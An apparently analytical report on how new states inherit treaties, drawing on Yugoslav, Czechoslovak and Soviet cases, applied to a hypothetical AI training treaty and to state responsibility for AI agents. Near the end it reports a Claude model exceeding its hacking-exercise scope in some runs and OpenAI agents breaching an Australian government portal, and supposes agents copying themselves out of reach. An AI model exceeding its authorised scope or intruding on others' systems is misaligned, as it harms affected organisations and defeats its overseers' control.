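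Territory can also pass between existing states, as Hong Kong did in 1997. A state that loses territory but continues to exist keeps its treaties, so State B's parent remains a party to the example treaty.

### The 1978 Convention

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) has one rule for former colonies and another for most other new states. Under the clean slate rule in Article 16, a newly independent state (a former dependent territory) does not have to keep a treaty in force merely because it applied there before. The new state can still choose to take over most treaties with many members by sending a notification of succession, a written statement that it consents to be bound. The other parties can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as its membership being incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

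Article 34 sets the opposite rule for secession and dissolution. A treaty that was in force for the whole of the old state stays in force for each new one, unless the states concerned agree otherwise or continuing it would defeat the treaty's purpose or radically change how it operates. The last two exceptions would not help State B much, because a licensing rule for AI training works the same way in a smaller country. Under Article 34, the example treaty would bind State B from its first day.

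*State Succession to Bilateral Treaties* (Dumberry, 2015) explains why former colonies got special treatment. A colony was usually seen as never having been part of the colonial power's own territory, and supporters of the clean slate wanted its people to exercise self-determination freely and escape economic domination. But a seceding province may have had as little say in its parent state's treaties as a colony did. According to Heche's *State Succession in Respect of Treaties and Notifications*, the International Law Commission at first planned to give seceding states a clean slate too, and to have treaties continue when a state dissolved. Under that plan, State B would have started free of the treaty.

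Dumberry calls the final text incoherent for treaties between two states, because the other state should also have to agree to a new partner. The objection is weaker for a treaty with 190 parties that is meant for everyone to join.

Mergers and transfers of land could open gaps in the example treaty's coverage. Under Article 31 of the 1978 Convention, if State A merged with a party, the treaty would continue only in the part of the new country where it had applied before, unless the new government extended it to the rest. A company could then escape the training limit in clause 1 by moving its work across an internal border. Under Article 15, if a party transferred a province to State A, the treaty would stop applying there. The drafters cannot oblige State A to extend the treaty to its new province, but they can forbid parties to transfer land containing large data centres to a non-party.

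Under Articles 11 and 12, succession does not affect boundaries set by treaty or certain treaty rules on how a territory may be used. Lawyers say such treaties "run with the land", much as a right of way can survive the sale of a field. Article 12 makes an exception for foreign military bases, which a new state does not have to keep.

### How much authority the Convention has

The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists 23 parties to the *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*. Eight came out of Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia, and none is a permanent member of the Security Council. The latest to join was Brazil, in 2019. The Convention was adopted in 1978 and took 18 years to enter into force. Its longest part deals with decolonisation, which was nearly over when it was adopted, though Dumberry gives Namibia in 1990 and East Timor in 2002 as recent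 cases.

A text with few parties can still state customary law. Devaney points out that the Commission's articles on state responsibility never became a treaty, but lawyers treat them as largely governing that subject. So the low number of parties does not show that Article 34 is wrong, but anyone who relies on the article against a non-party has to prove that it is custom.

Dumberry also describes what the lawyer Brigitte Stern called a "hidden defect" in the Convention. A new state has signed nothing on the day it comes into being, so it is not a party to the Convention that is supposed to decide which treaties it inherits. Using Article 34 to bind State B to Article 34 would be circular. The Czech Republic and Slovakia avoided the problem by choosing to declare that they would apply the Convention to their own separation. Montenegro also chose to take the Convention over, notifying the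 UN in October 2006 with effect from its independence that June.

### Bosnia's case and Weeramantry's opinion

In March 1993 Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, under the Genocide Convention. The old Yugoslavia had ratified the convention in 1950. Bosnia had sent the UN a notice of succession in December 1992, backdated to its independence on 6 March that year. In court it argued that the convention had bound it from independence even without the notice, because new states succeed automatically to human rights treaties. Yugoslavia denied that succession was automatic and argued that the notice was at most an accession, which would take effect only after 90 days, so Bosnia had sued nine days too early.

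The International Court of Justice (1996) let Bosnia's case under the Genocide Convention proceed without ruling on automatic succession. The judges did not have to decide whether Bosnia had become a party automatically or through its notice of succession, because either way it was a party by the day it sued. They also held that they could consider events from the beginning of the conflict, since nothing in the convention limited their jurisdiction to later events. This gave Bosnia much of what automatic succession would have given it.

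One of the judges, Christopher Weeramantry, agreed with the result but thought it dangerous to leave the question unanswered. *Separate Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) begins with the case for the clean slate. Nearly eighty states became independent in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and many found that colonial governments had made commitments for them. Britain had negotiated 300 treaties that supposedly applied to Nigeria. If such treaties automatically bind a new state, its people lose an important part of their right of self-determination. The principle of consent also supports the clean slate, since the treaties were a bargain between other states.

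Weeramantry nevertheless concluded that new states succeed automatically to the Genocide Convention. Otherwise people would lose the convention's protection when their state broke up, which is when they are most likely to need it. The old state could also prolong the gap in protection by delaying recognition of the new one. The Human Rights Committee reasons similarly about the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

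He also relied on an argument by the lawyer Wilfred Jenks. Existing custom already binds a new state, but states now make much of their shared law through large treaties. Jenks saw no clear reason why a new state should be free of a widely accepted rule only because the rule began in a treaty.

The argument about a gap carries over well to clause 1. A prohibited training run might take a week, and State B could easily need longer than that to appoint a foreign minister. Much of Weeramantry's other reasoning does not carry over, because clause 1 restrains an industry and clause 3 requires payments. He thought a human rights treaty takes nothing from a new state, because it only confirms rights that people already have. He also warned against widening the exceptions to the clean slate too far, and mentioned treaties that impose economic burdens.

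Jenks's argument depends on how widely states have accepted a rule, so it is stronger for a treaty with 190 parties. But like customary law, it supports binding new states to the basic prohibition in clause 1 much better than to the provisions on inspectors, the budget or the court.

### The Danube dams

The International Court of Justice decided in 1997 that one kind of treaty passes to a new state. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in 1992. Czechoslovakia dissolved a few months later, and Hungary then argued that Slovakia had never become a party to the treaty.

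In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary and held that Article 12 of the 1978 Convention reflects customary law. The 1977 treaty had created rights and obligations attached to a stretch of the Danube, so the end of Czechoslovakia did not affect the treaty, which bound Slovakia from 1 January 1993. The court did not decide whether Article 34 is also customary law.

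Wording clause 1 as a restriction on land ("no party's territory may be used for unlicensed training") probably wouldn't bring it under this ruling. A court would probably look for obligations tied to a particular place, such as a river or the Åland Islands. If wording were enough, governments could turn almost any treaty into a territorial one, and new states would no longer start with a clean slate.

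The drafters would have a better chance with an annex that listed existing large data centres and restricted the use of each site for the benefit of all the parties. They could attach inspection rights to the same sites. If State B inherited a listed site, it would struggle to deny that the restriction came with the land. It could still build a new data centre elsewhere, which the annex would not cover.

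### What new states have done

Tanganyika became independent in December 1961. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, offered to go on applying Britain's bilateral treaties for two years while his government reviewed them. Any it had not renewed by then would lapse unless customary law kept them in force. The trial period gave treaty partners some stability and a small foreign ministry time to read the treaties it had inherited. Other new states adopted the approach, which became known as the Nyerere doctrine.

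More recent practice comes mostly from the break-up of states. Heche used UN records to count the treaties that new states took over by succession:

| New state | Treaties with many members that bound the old state | Treaties taken over by succession | How the new state put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (1993) | 221 | 286, including bilateral ones | "considers itself bound", citing international law |
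| Slovakia (1993) | 221 | 265, including bilateral ones | "considers itself bound", citing international law |
| Serbia and Montenegro | 224 | 202 | "succeeds" to the treaties |
| Croatia | 224 | 184 | "has decided" to be considered a party |
| Slovenia | 224 | 182 | Accepts continuity in principle, citing custom |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 224 | 180 | Separate notices for each treaty |
| Macedonia | 224 | 155 | Separate notices, then a general one in 2007 |
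| Montenegro (2006) | 350 | 343 | "decided to succeed" |
| South Sudan (2011) | 86 | 1 | No general notice |

The high numbers are ambiguous evidence for Article 34, because a government that takes over a treaty by choice leaves the same record as one that believes it must. The wording of the notices can help distinguish the two. The Czech and Slovak governments wrote as if the law already bound them, whereas Croatia and Montenegro described taking over the treaties as their own decision. Slovenia cited customary law but still wanted a legal examination of each treaty first, because some might have lapsed or become outdated.

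South Sudan is the clearest case against automatic succession. It succeeded only to the landmine convention. It joined about 24 other treaties by accession, including the UN Convention against Torture, although it could have succeeded to them. By acceding, South Sudan treated itself as a non-party until it joined. If State B did the same with the example treaty, clause 1 would not cover anything its laboratories had finished training before it joined.

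The UN's record-keeping also counts against automatic succession. According to Heche, the Secretary-General lists a new state as a party only after it sends a notice naming the particular treaty. A general promise to honour the old state's commitments is not enough. So even if Article 34 did bind State B, the official list would not include it until it sent such a notice.

Heche still regards automatic succession as customary law, or at least as a strong presumption, for states that separate. Devaney disagrees, because Eritrea and the former Soviet republics did not follow the rule consistently. Devaney's view is stronger, given South Sudan's conduct and the Court's silence. Heche also found that existing parties almost never objected to notices of succession. That is good evidence that a new state has a right to take over a treaty, but it does not show that it has a duty to.

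Humanitarian treaties should be the easiest case for automatic succession, since Weeramantry's reasons apply to them most directly. *Revisiting State Succession to Humanitarian Treaties* (Rasulov, 2003) found that, with minor exceptions, successor states after the Cold War did not behave as if succession to these treaties were automatic, and that in practice the treaties did not continue without a break. Rasulov thought automatic succession had enough legitimacy to become law in future, and wanted treaty bodies and the officials who keep the lists of parties to press new states harder. But if new governments did not feel automatically bound by treaties against atrocities, the parties to an AI treaty can hardly count on State B to feel bound by it.

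Taking over a treaty may still influence how a new state behaves. Comstock's *Succession* (2021) compares human rights records after states succeeded to treaties with records after ratification, and looks closely at the Czech Republic and Slovakia. It finds that records changed more after succession, and argues that new states use succession to win legitimacy from the UN and other governments, and that the extra attention makes them more accountable.

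The treaties may not have caused the difference, because many of these states were becoming democracies at the same time and would probably have improved their records anyway. Successor states are also few, and they chose which treaties to take over. The study is therefore only weak evidence that State B would obey a training limit, especially if it secedes under a military government.

### What the drafters can offer State B

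The drafters should not count on State B being bound until it agrees in writing. They can make agreeing easy and give existing parties duties in the meantime.

The obvious step is to include a successor clause, which states that any state formed from a party's territory is also a party. Under Article 10 of the 1978 Convention, such a clause takes effect only if the new state expressly accepts it in writing. The clause is still useful because, once State B accepts, its membership normally dates back to its first day as a state. If State B acceded instead, it would not be a party for the period before its accession. The drafters should add that the clause does not replace any rule of automatic succession. Otherwise, State B could argue that the treaty had made its membership optional.

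The treaty should also cover membership of its institutions. Otherwise, State B could be bound by clause 1 without having a vote in the body that sets the limit. Devaney notes that new states have generally had to apply to join international organisations, although the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have let successors take over membership if they meet the conditions. The treaty should give State B a seat as soon as it accepts, and divide the parent state's budget share between the two countries.

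A harsher option is to forbid parties from recognising a new state until it joins. This binds the 190 parties, including State B's neighbours, but puts no duty on State B. The great powers tried something similar in 1878, when they made Romania's recognition depend on equal rights for religious minorities. Romania changed its constitution just enough to satisfy them, and most of its Jewish residents went without citizenship for another forty years.

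Withholding recognition could also backfire. On the prevailing view, a state can exist without recognition, so State B could keep training models in the meantime, and a party that wanted good relations with it might recognise it anyway. In the Bosnian case, Yugoslavia argued that a treaty could not operate between states that did not recognise each other. The International Court of Justice avoided deciding the question, so State B might make the same argument against the parties.

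The Genocide Convention is open to any UN member, so Bosnia's admission to the UN in May 1992 settled its right to join, regardless of Yugoslavia's view of how Bosnia had become independent. If the example treaty were open only to UN members, State B might be unable to join until other states recognised it, and they might withhold recognition until it joined. The drafters should open the treaty to any state and let a majority of the parties settle doubtful cases.

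A devolution agreement is a new state's promise to its predecessor that it will take over the predecessor's treaties. Nigeria made one with Britain by exchange of letters on the day it became independent. Under Article 8, such an agreement does not by itself create obligations towards the other parties, so State B would owe the promise only to its predecessor. Article 9 applies the same rule to a declaration that a new state makes on its own. The example treaty could require any party that negotiates a separation to obtain the new state's promise to send its notice of succession by a fixed date. That would work for a separation as orderly as Czechoslovakia's, but a region that secedes by force is unlikely to sign anything with its former government.

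Provisional application comes closest to Nyerere's trial period. Under Article 27, a newly independent state can announce that it will apply a treaty provisionally, and the treaty then operates between it and each party that agrees, expressly or by its conduct. Either side can normally end this on 12 months' notice, and it also ends if the new state announces that it will not become a party. These articles cover former colonies, so the drafters would have to write an equivalent for State B. They could have every party agree in advance, so that the treaty applied from the day State B sent its letter, and they could remove the quick exit.

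| Provision | Does it bind State B? | Whom else does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Successor clause | Only after written acceptance | Existing parties, which must admit State B if it accepts |
| Condition on recognition | No | Existing parties |
| Devolution agreement | Only towards its parent | The parent, on its own promises |
| Provisional application | Yes, from its own notice until the arrangement ends | Parties that have agreed to it |

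None of these binds State B if it refuses everything. The parties could then treat it like State A and deny it chips, though it might already have a data centre full of them. In a negotiated separation, the treaty could forbid the parent state to hand over large chip clusters until State B had accepted clause 1. The parent state is a party and still controls the hardware, so this duty is easier to enforce than any that depends on State B.

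### A state with no predecessor

All the rules on succession assume that one state has replaced another. A settlement on Mars that declared independence would not be replacing a state, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory beyond Earth. No state would have been responsible for that land in the way the 1978 Convention requires. Neither the clean slate rule nor automatic succession would apply, and no predecessor would exist to sign a devolution agreement. Customary law would presumably bind the new state, but the example treaty would not.

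Before independence, the parties could also regulate the settlers through the 1967 treaty, under which a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft and stations on its register and the people in them, and is responsible for what its companies do in space. The drafters could extend clause 1 to training on any registered station. They could also require parties to license a settlement only if its founders promised to accept the treaty should they ever form a state. That promise would bind only the founders, who might be dead by independence, so the new state would still have to accede for itself. Until it could make its own chips, the parties could refuse to ship it any.

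## How the Soviet successor states came under nuclear treaties

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four new states held the weapons that its nuclear treaties regulated. VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* puts the total at nearly 30,000 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. State B would be in a similar position if it seceded with a large data centre on its land.

By the end of 1996 no Soviet nuclear weapons remained outside Russia, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) uses archives and interviews from the former Soviet Union and the United States to reconstruct how this happened. The table combines her counts of long-range weapons with dates from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. The two sources differ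 by a month on when the last warheads left Ukraine.

| State | Long-range weapons on its territory | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 81 missiles with one warhead each | July 1993 | November 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 missiles with 1,040 warheads; 40 bombers with 370 cruise missiles | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | 176 missiles with 1,240 warheads; 44 bombers with about 600 cruise missiles | December 1994 | May or June 1996 |

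### Why inheritance gave the wrong answer

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. Each side was to cut its deployed long-range forces from about 10,000 warheads to below 6,000. The treaty was still not in force when the Soviet Union dissolved five months later, so, as Budjeryn noted in *The Power of the NPT* (2016), automatic succession could not bind the new states to it.

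The Non-Proliferation Treaty was harder to deal with because it was in force. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and there were five of these, including the Soviet Union. If all four successors had inherited the Soviet place, there would have been eight. If they had inherited no treaty obligations, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would have had nuclear weapons and no duty under the treaty. Other governments wanted these three to promise not to have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had never made that promise, so they could not inherit it.

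American officials generally preferred new states to continue their predecessor's treaties, but they judged that this case fell under the 1978 Convention's exception for successions that would conflict with a treaty's object and purpose. In April 1992 Thomas Graham, the general counsel of the US arms control agency, argued that the negotiators had intended there never to be more than five nuclear-weapon states. Budjeryn thinks this argument was open to challenge, because one could also read the treaty's purpose as stopping the weapons from spreading to new places, and these weapons had been in the three republics for years.

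### Russia's claim and the Lisbon Protocol

On 13 January 1992, Russia's foreign ministry asked other governments to treat Russia as the party, in place of the Soviet Union, to all treaties in force. Nobody contested Russia's status as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

START caused more trouble. The United States first proposed that only Russia should ratify it and then make separate agreements with the other three. All three objected, including Belarus, which cooperated on almost everything else. They wanted equal standing as successors and a vote in their own parliaments. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, asked how a country that was promising to be nuclear-free could join a treaty about nuclear arsenals. But the three states had the missiles on their territory and could have turned American inspectors away, so the United States changed its plan.

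The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol to START in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Under Article I of the *Lisbon Protocol*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, the four former Soviet states took over the Soviet Union's START obligations. Article V required Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time".

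The American commentary on the protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, explains several of the drafting choices:

- The four states were successors only "in connection with the Treaty", so the protocol did not decide who inherited any other Soviet agreement.
- They shared the Soviet limits instead of receiving separate quotas.
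- Article V has no deadline because Ukraine said it could not guarantee when its parliament would act.
- The three promised to remove all nuclear weapons within seven years of START's entry into force, but did so in separate letters. They would not accept a protocol that visibly treated them worse than Russia.

The letters would bind the three states only if START was ratified, and START could not enter into force until all five states had ratified it. In November 1992 Russia's parliament added that Russia would not exchange ratifications until the three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These conditions were meant to keep pressure on the three, but they also allowed any one of them to delay START for all five.

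### Three routes to consent

Belarus voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 4 February 1993, without first asking for money or security guarantees. An American negotiator said that persuading Belarus was like kicking at an open door.

In the spring of 1992, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, called his country a "temporary" nuclear state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Soviet nuclear tests there had begun in 1949, before the treaty's 1967 cut-off. James Baker, the US secretary of state, replied that the treaty had no such category. Nazarbayev gave way in May while visiting Washington, where he also hoped to settle an oil deal with Chevron. Kazakhstan ratified START that July, but waited until December 1993 to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that it would get any concessions Ukraine won.

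Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it intended to become nuclear-free, and by June 1992 it had sent its short-range nuclear weapons to Russia. That December its foreign ministry argued that all four successors had an equal right to become nuclear-weapon states. The ministry said Ukraine was choosing not to use this right but still owned the components of the warheads on its land. President Leonid Kravchuk saw ownership as a matter of equality with Russia and a basis for claiming compensation. Some members of parliament wanted to keep 46 modern missiles temporarily, but very few people proposed a permanent nuclear deterrent.

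On 18 November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START but rejected Article V of the protocol. It agreed to dismantle only 36 per cent of the missiles and bombers and 42 per cent of the warheads, and asked for compensation and security guarantees. Russia and the United States found these terms unacceptable and stepped up negotiations. In January 1994 the three presidents agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and that the United States would cover the cost. A secret annex extended the compensation to the short-range weapons that Ukraine had already given up.

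Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions on START in February 1994, but did not vote to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 16 November. Even then, it insisted that Ukraine owned the weapons, and declared that it would treat the use of force against Ukraine's territory as an extraordinary event that permits withdrawal from the treaty. On 5 December, in Budapest, Ukraine delivered its accession, received written security assurances and exchanged START ratifications with the other four parties. START entered into force that day, more than three years after its signature.

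### What persuaded them

As successors to the Soviet Union, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had a strong argument for joining START as equals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, succession hindered disarmament, because Ukraine and Kazakhstan cited their Soviet inheritance as a reason to keep nuclear status, at least for a while.

Moscow's control of the launch systems made keeping the weapons less attractive. In April 1992 a Ukrainian missile engineer advised his government that it could not add a button to block a launch without Russia's agreement. Stanislau Shushkevich, the speaker of Belarus's parliament, told its members that they could not use the missiles for defence because they did not control them. Ukraine was better placed to take control eventually, but its officials doubted that it had the time or money to build an independent deterrent. Moscow's control helps explain why no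 government seriously tried to keep the weapons for good, but not why Belarus agreed readily to give them up while Ukraine held out, since Moscow controlled the launch systems in both countries.

Budjeryn gives more weight to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than earlier writers did. Her best evidence is that nobody disputed the new states' inheritance of Soviet conventional arms, whereas claims to the nuclear weapons had to be reconciled with a treaty that nearly every country had joined. In February 1993 Ukraine's own foreign ministry warned that the country would violate the non-proliferation system if it kept the nuclear weapons. Budjeryn thinks that without the treaty, disarmament might have taken longer and required more effort from the United States.

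It is difficult to separate the new states' respect for the treaty from their fear of the governments behind it. The United States and its allies had told them that diplomatic recognition depended on a promise to join, although Washington recognised Kazakhstan on little more than Nazarbayev's private word. Budjeryn argues that pressure from Washington and Moscow might have backfired without a widely accepted rule to justify it. That is plausible, particularly for Ukraine, but we have no comparable case without the treaty to test it against.

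Money and assurances seem to have affected when Ukraine joined more than whether it would. In 1992 the United States set aside $175 million to help Ukraine dismantle weapons, but the parliament still attached its conditions a year later. The agreement on compensation then helped remove those conditions, and the promise of a formal security document helped the next president, Leonid Kuchma, win the final vote. Belarus received its first $59 million only after it had voted.

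### What happened to the assurances

In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and borders and refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to consult one another if questions arose, but they did not promise to defend Ukraine. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the text, recalls in Averre's *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin* (2026) that the Russian and Ukrainian versions used a word meaning "guarantees". He was told to get both delegations to state for the record that the word meant only "assurances".

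The deal removed the weapons, and the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) calls it a non-proliferation success. But in 2014 Russia seized Crimea. Russia's foreign minister declined to attend consultations in Paris, and the British, American and Ukrainian ministers met without him. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the war continues.

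Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October 2014, but many scholars regard it as political commitments rather than a binding treaty, according to E-International Relations' *Signed, Sealed and Irrelevant*. A more formal document might not have made much difference, because the UN Charter already forbade Russia to attack. The other two signatories had not promised Ukraine specific help. The memorandum did provide for an appeal to the Security Council, but Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* notes that this covered aggression involving nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there.

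It is uncertain whether Ukraine would have been safer if it had kept the weapons. The E-International Relations commentary argues that Ukraine would have been a much-feared power if it had made even a fraction of them usable. Pifer points out that most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia, and doubts that Western countries would have worked closely with a nuclear-armed Ukraine.

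The breach has probably made the next bargain of this kind harder to reach. Budjeryn and Umland (2021) argue in *Damage Control* that it undermined the rationale of the non-proliferation system, because the assurances came from the three governments that act as the treaty's official keepers. Kuchma now wants any new security deal to specify exactly who does what, and in which circumstances. He told Newsweek that he had trusted Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president in 1994, and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. A state that hands over its weapons cannot easily get them back, and the protection it receives in return depends on future governments.

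State B would have the same problem if it feared its former government, which is a party and would probably be among those offering assurances. It could reasonably ask for protection to be in place before it gave up any chips. The parties could provide protection in stages as State B gave up its chips, or commit in advance to stop chip sales to any state that attacked it.

### Lessons for State B

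The example treaty should be easier to inherit than the Non-Proliferation Treaty was, because it does not divide its parties into those that may have the dangerous technology and those that may not. If State B inherited clause 1, it would have the same training limit as its parent. State B could still make a version of Kazakhstan's argument about licences. If the parent had licensed a large data centre in the breakaway region, State B might claim the licence as its own. The drafters should specify that such licences lapse at independence and that State B can apply for new ones once it joins. If the treaty gave each country a quota, the two states could share one until they agreed how to divide it, as the four Soviet successors did with the START limits.

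The drafters should also avoid making the treaty's operation depend on State B's accession. Russia's condition had that effect on START, so Ukraine's delay held up the treaty for the other four states.

The delay is more worrying. Three years passed between the Soviet collapse and Ukraine's accession, and nearly two more before the last weapons left Belarus. Moscow controlled the launch systems throughout, whereas State B might be able to use its data centre from the first day. The drafters would need some equivalent of Moscow's control, such as a lock that shuts down large computing clusters unless the treaty's inspectors regularly authorise them. This would help only if engineers could build a lock that the country holding the chips could not remove.

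This evidence comes from a single collapse, and the three states' decisions were not independent, since all three negotiated with the same two powers and Kazakhstan adjusted its timing to Ukraine's. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because Washington and Moscow wanted the same result, and Ukraine and Belarus had turned against nuclear technology after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The case shows that new states can agree to give up nuclear weapons they inherited, but it is weak evidence of how often they will.

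State B would probably ask for more than Ukraine did, because a data centre can earn money immediately, while Ukraine's warheads were expensive to maintain and Ukraine could not launch them. The parties would have one advantage, because State B would need them for replacement chips, much as Ukraine needed Russia to service its warheads, but that dependence might take years to matter.

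## Who is legally bound when an AI agent acts

Agent C cannot join the example treaty as Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because C is not a state. If C trains a model above the limit in clause 1 without a licence, the parties can argue that the treaty binds C itself, or they can hold a state responsible for what C did.

Binding C directly would have some precedent, because international law already puts duties on people and groups that never signed a treaty and may not have existed when states made it.

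### People and rebel groups

After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal rejected the defence that international law concerns only states, and convicted individual German leaders. The Genocide Convention requires its parties to punish anyone who commits genocide, including private individuals, and it covers people born long after 1948. The International Criminal Court can try a person for a crime committed on a member country's territory even if that person's country never joined the court.

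The court could not try C, because the court's statute covers only "natural persons" (human beings). Prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge, and the main penalty is prison. States could amend the statute, but they would have to decide how to punish software, since deleting one copy of C would leave any others running. They could more easily prosecute the people who build or help an agent, but they would first have to make exceeding a training limit an international crime, which it is not today.

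Rebel groups are a closer comparison, because they act as organisations and reject the authority of the state around them. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets minimum rules for civil wars. It binds "each Party to the conflict", rebels included, to treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, and forbids murder, torture and hostage-taking. Even a group that formed last year has these duties. Lawyers rarely dispute that, but they disagree about why, and each explanation would cover a different set of AI agents.

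The most common explanation is that a state legislates for everyone under its jurisdiction when it ratifies a treaty. A criminal code binds people who reject the government, and on this view a treaty can do the same. Critics object that rebels' duties then depend on the authority of the government they are trying to overthrow. The explanation also fits poorly when foreign fighters operate from across a border. It would work for Agent C, which runs on a party's territory, but not for Agent D, because State A never ratified the treaty.

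Some lawyers argue instead that a group takes on a government's duties by acting as one, for example by controlling territory or claiming to represent the country. This argument works for a movement that collects taxes and runs courts, but not for a small band hiding in the hills. It would not work for C either, because C governs nobody.

Courts have often relied on customary law to bind rebel groups. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated the rules in Common Article 3 as a minimum for every armed conflict. The appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone held in 2004 that humanitarian law binds all parties to a conflict, although only states can join the treaties. These rulings establish that rebels are bound, but they don't fully explain why rules that states made through their own practice should apply to anyone else. An AI agent is further than a rebel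 group from being bound by custom, because no customary rule limits AI training and states do not treat AI agents as having duties of their own.

An armed group can also consent to its duties. Common Article 3 encourages the two sides to make special agreements, and dozens of armed groups have signed pledges on subjects such as landmines, drafted by the Swiss organisation Geneva Call. These pledges may improve behaviour, but if consent were the only basis for the duties, a group could avoid those duties by refusing. An AI agent could easily write that it accepts the example treaty, but this would mean little if its developer had trained it to write that and could train the next version to write the opposite.

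The legislative explanation therefore applies best to the AI agent, and it applies only through a state. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that the non-state bodies with standing in international law were created by states or resemble them, and that all of them ultimately consist of human beings. Police can enforce the law against a rebel commander by arresting him, but arresting C's operator enforces it against the operator, not against C.

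### When an agent's conduct counts as a state's

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which governments and courts widely accept as customary law, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is the test that decides whether conduct counts as the act of a state. Four of the grounds for it matter most here:

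| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | An AI agent that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The state's organs, such as ministries and armed forces | One that a defence ministry runs |
| 5 | Bodies with legal power to exercise governmental authority | One that a private company uses to decide visa applications for the state |
| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | One that a contractor uses for an intelligence agency's operation |
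| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state adopts as its own | A hacker's agent whose attack a government later claims |

Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when its organs, or the bodies covered by Article 5, exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A recent case in Britain shows why this matters for AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If one of those organisations had been a foreign ministry, Britain could not have avoided attribution merely by showing that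 nobody at the institute wanted the intrusion. The foreign government would still have had to show that the intrusion broke an obligation Britain owed it.

Article 8 has no equivalent rule for private contractors. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. A government could therefore reduce its exposure by hiring a company to run its agents. The International Court of Justice has also set a high standard for control. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, but did not attribute their atrocities to the United States because the evidence did not show that Washington had effective control of the operations in question.

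Article 11 can apply even when a state had no role at the start. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the Court did not attribute the initial attack to Iran. But Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, then endorsed the occupation and refused to end it, which made it an act of the state. A government that discovered an unlicensed model and publicly claimed it as a national achievement might be in the same position.

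Lawyers wrote all these rules with people in mind. The Commission's commentary explains that a state cannot act by itself, so an act of the state must involve "some action or omission" by one or more people. Some scholars conclude that an AI agent cannot be a state's agent under present law. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that "some action" could include configuring, instructing or switching on an AI agent. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility, though it complicates the responsibility of individuals. Her view is persuasive for a weapon that an army has bought and deployed. According to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, a state may also be responsible for failing to ensure, during development or acquisition, that systems comply with international law.

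*Treaty-Following AI* argues that the conduct of a state's AI agents should be attributable to the state even if the agents have no legal personality. A deployed agent depends completely on the state's computers, much as a militia might depend on its money and weapons. The state also instructs the agent and can, at least in principle, stop it mid-operation. It could not stop a militia that way, which it controls mainly by threatening to withdraw support.

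The point about stopping the agent is the weaker part of the argument, because a state may not notice what its agent is doing, and the agent may have copied itself elsewhere. Articles 4 and 7 avoid this problem, because a state is responsible for its organs even when it has lost control of them. The paper also suggests that a treaty could settle the matter expressly. A sentence in the example treaty attributing to each party every AI agent it deploys would remove the incentive to use contractors. It would also help if governments built agents to obey the treaty, because a capable agent might otherwise reason that the treaty did not apply to it, since it was neither a party nor part of a state.

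### The duty to prevent harm

Many agents will work for companies. In June 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, a private American company, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not reach individual medical records and that Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months later. The United States did not run the agents, so the breach would count as its act only if it had instructed or controlled them.

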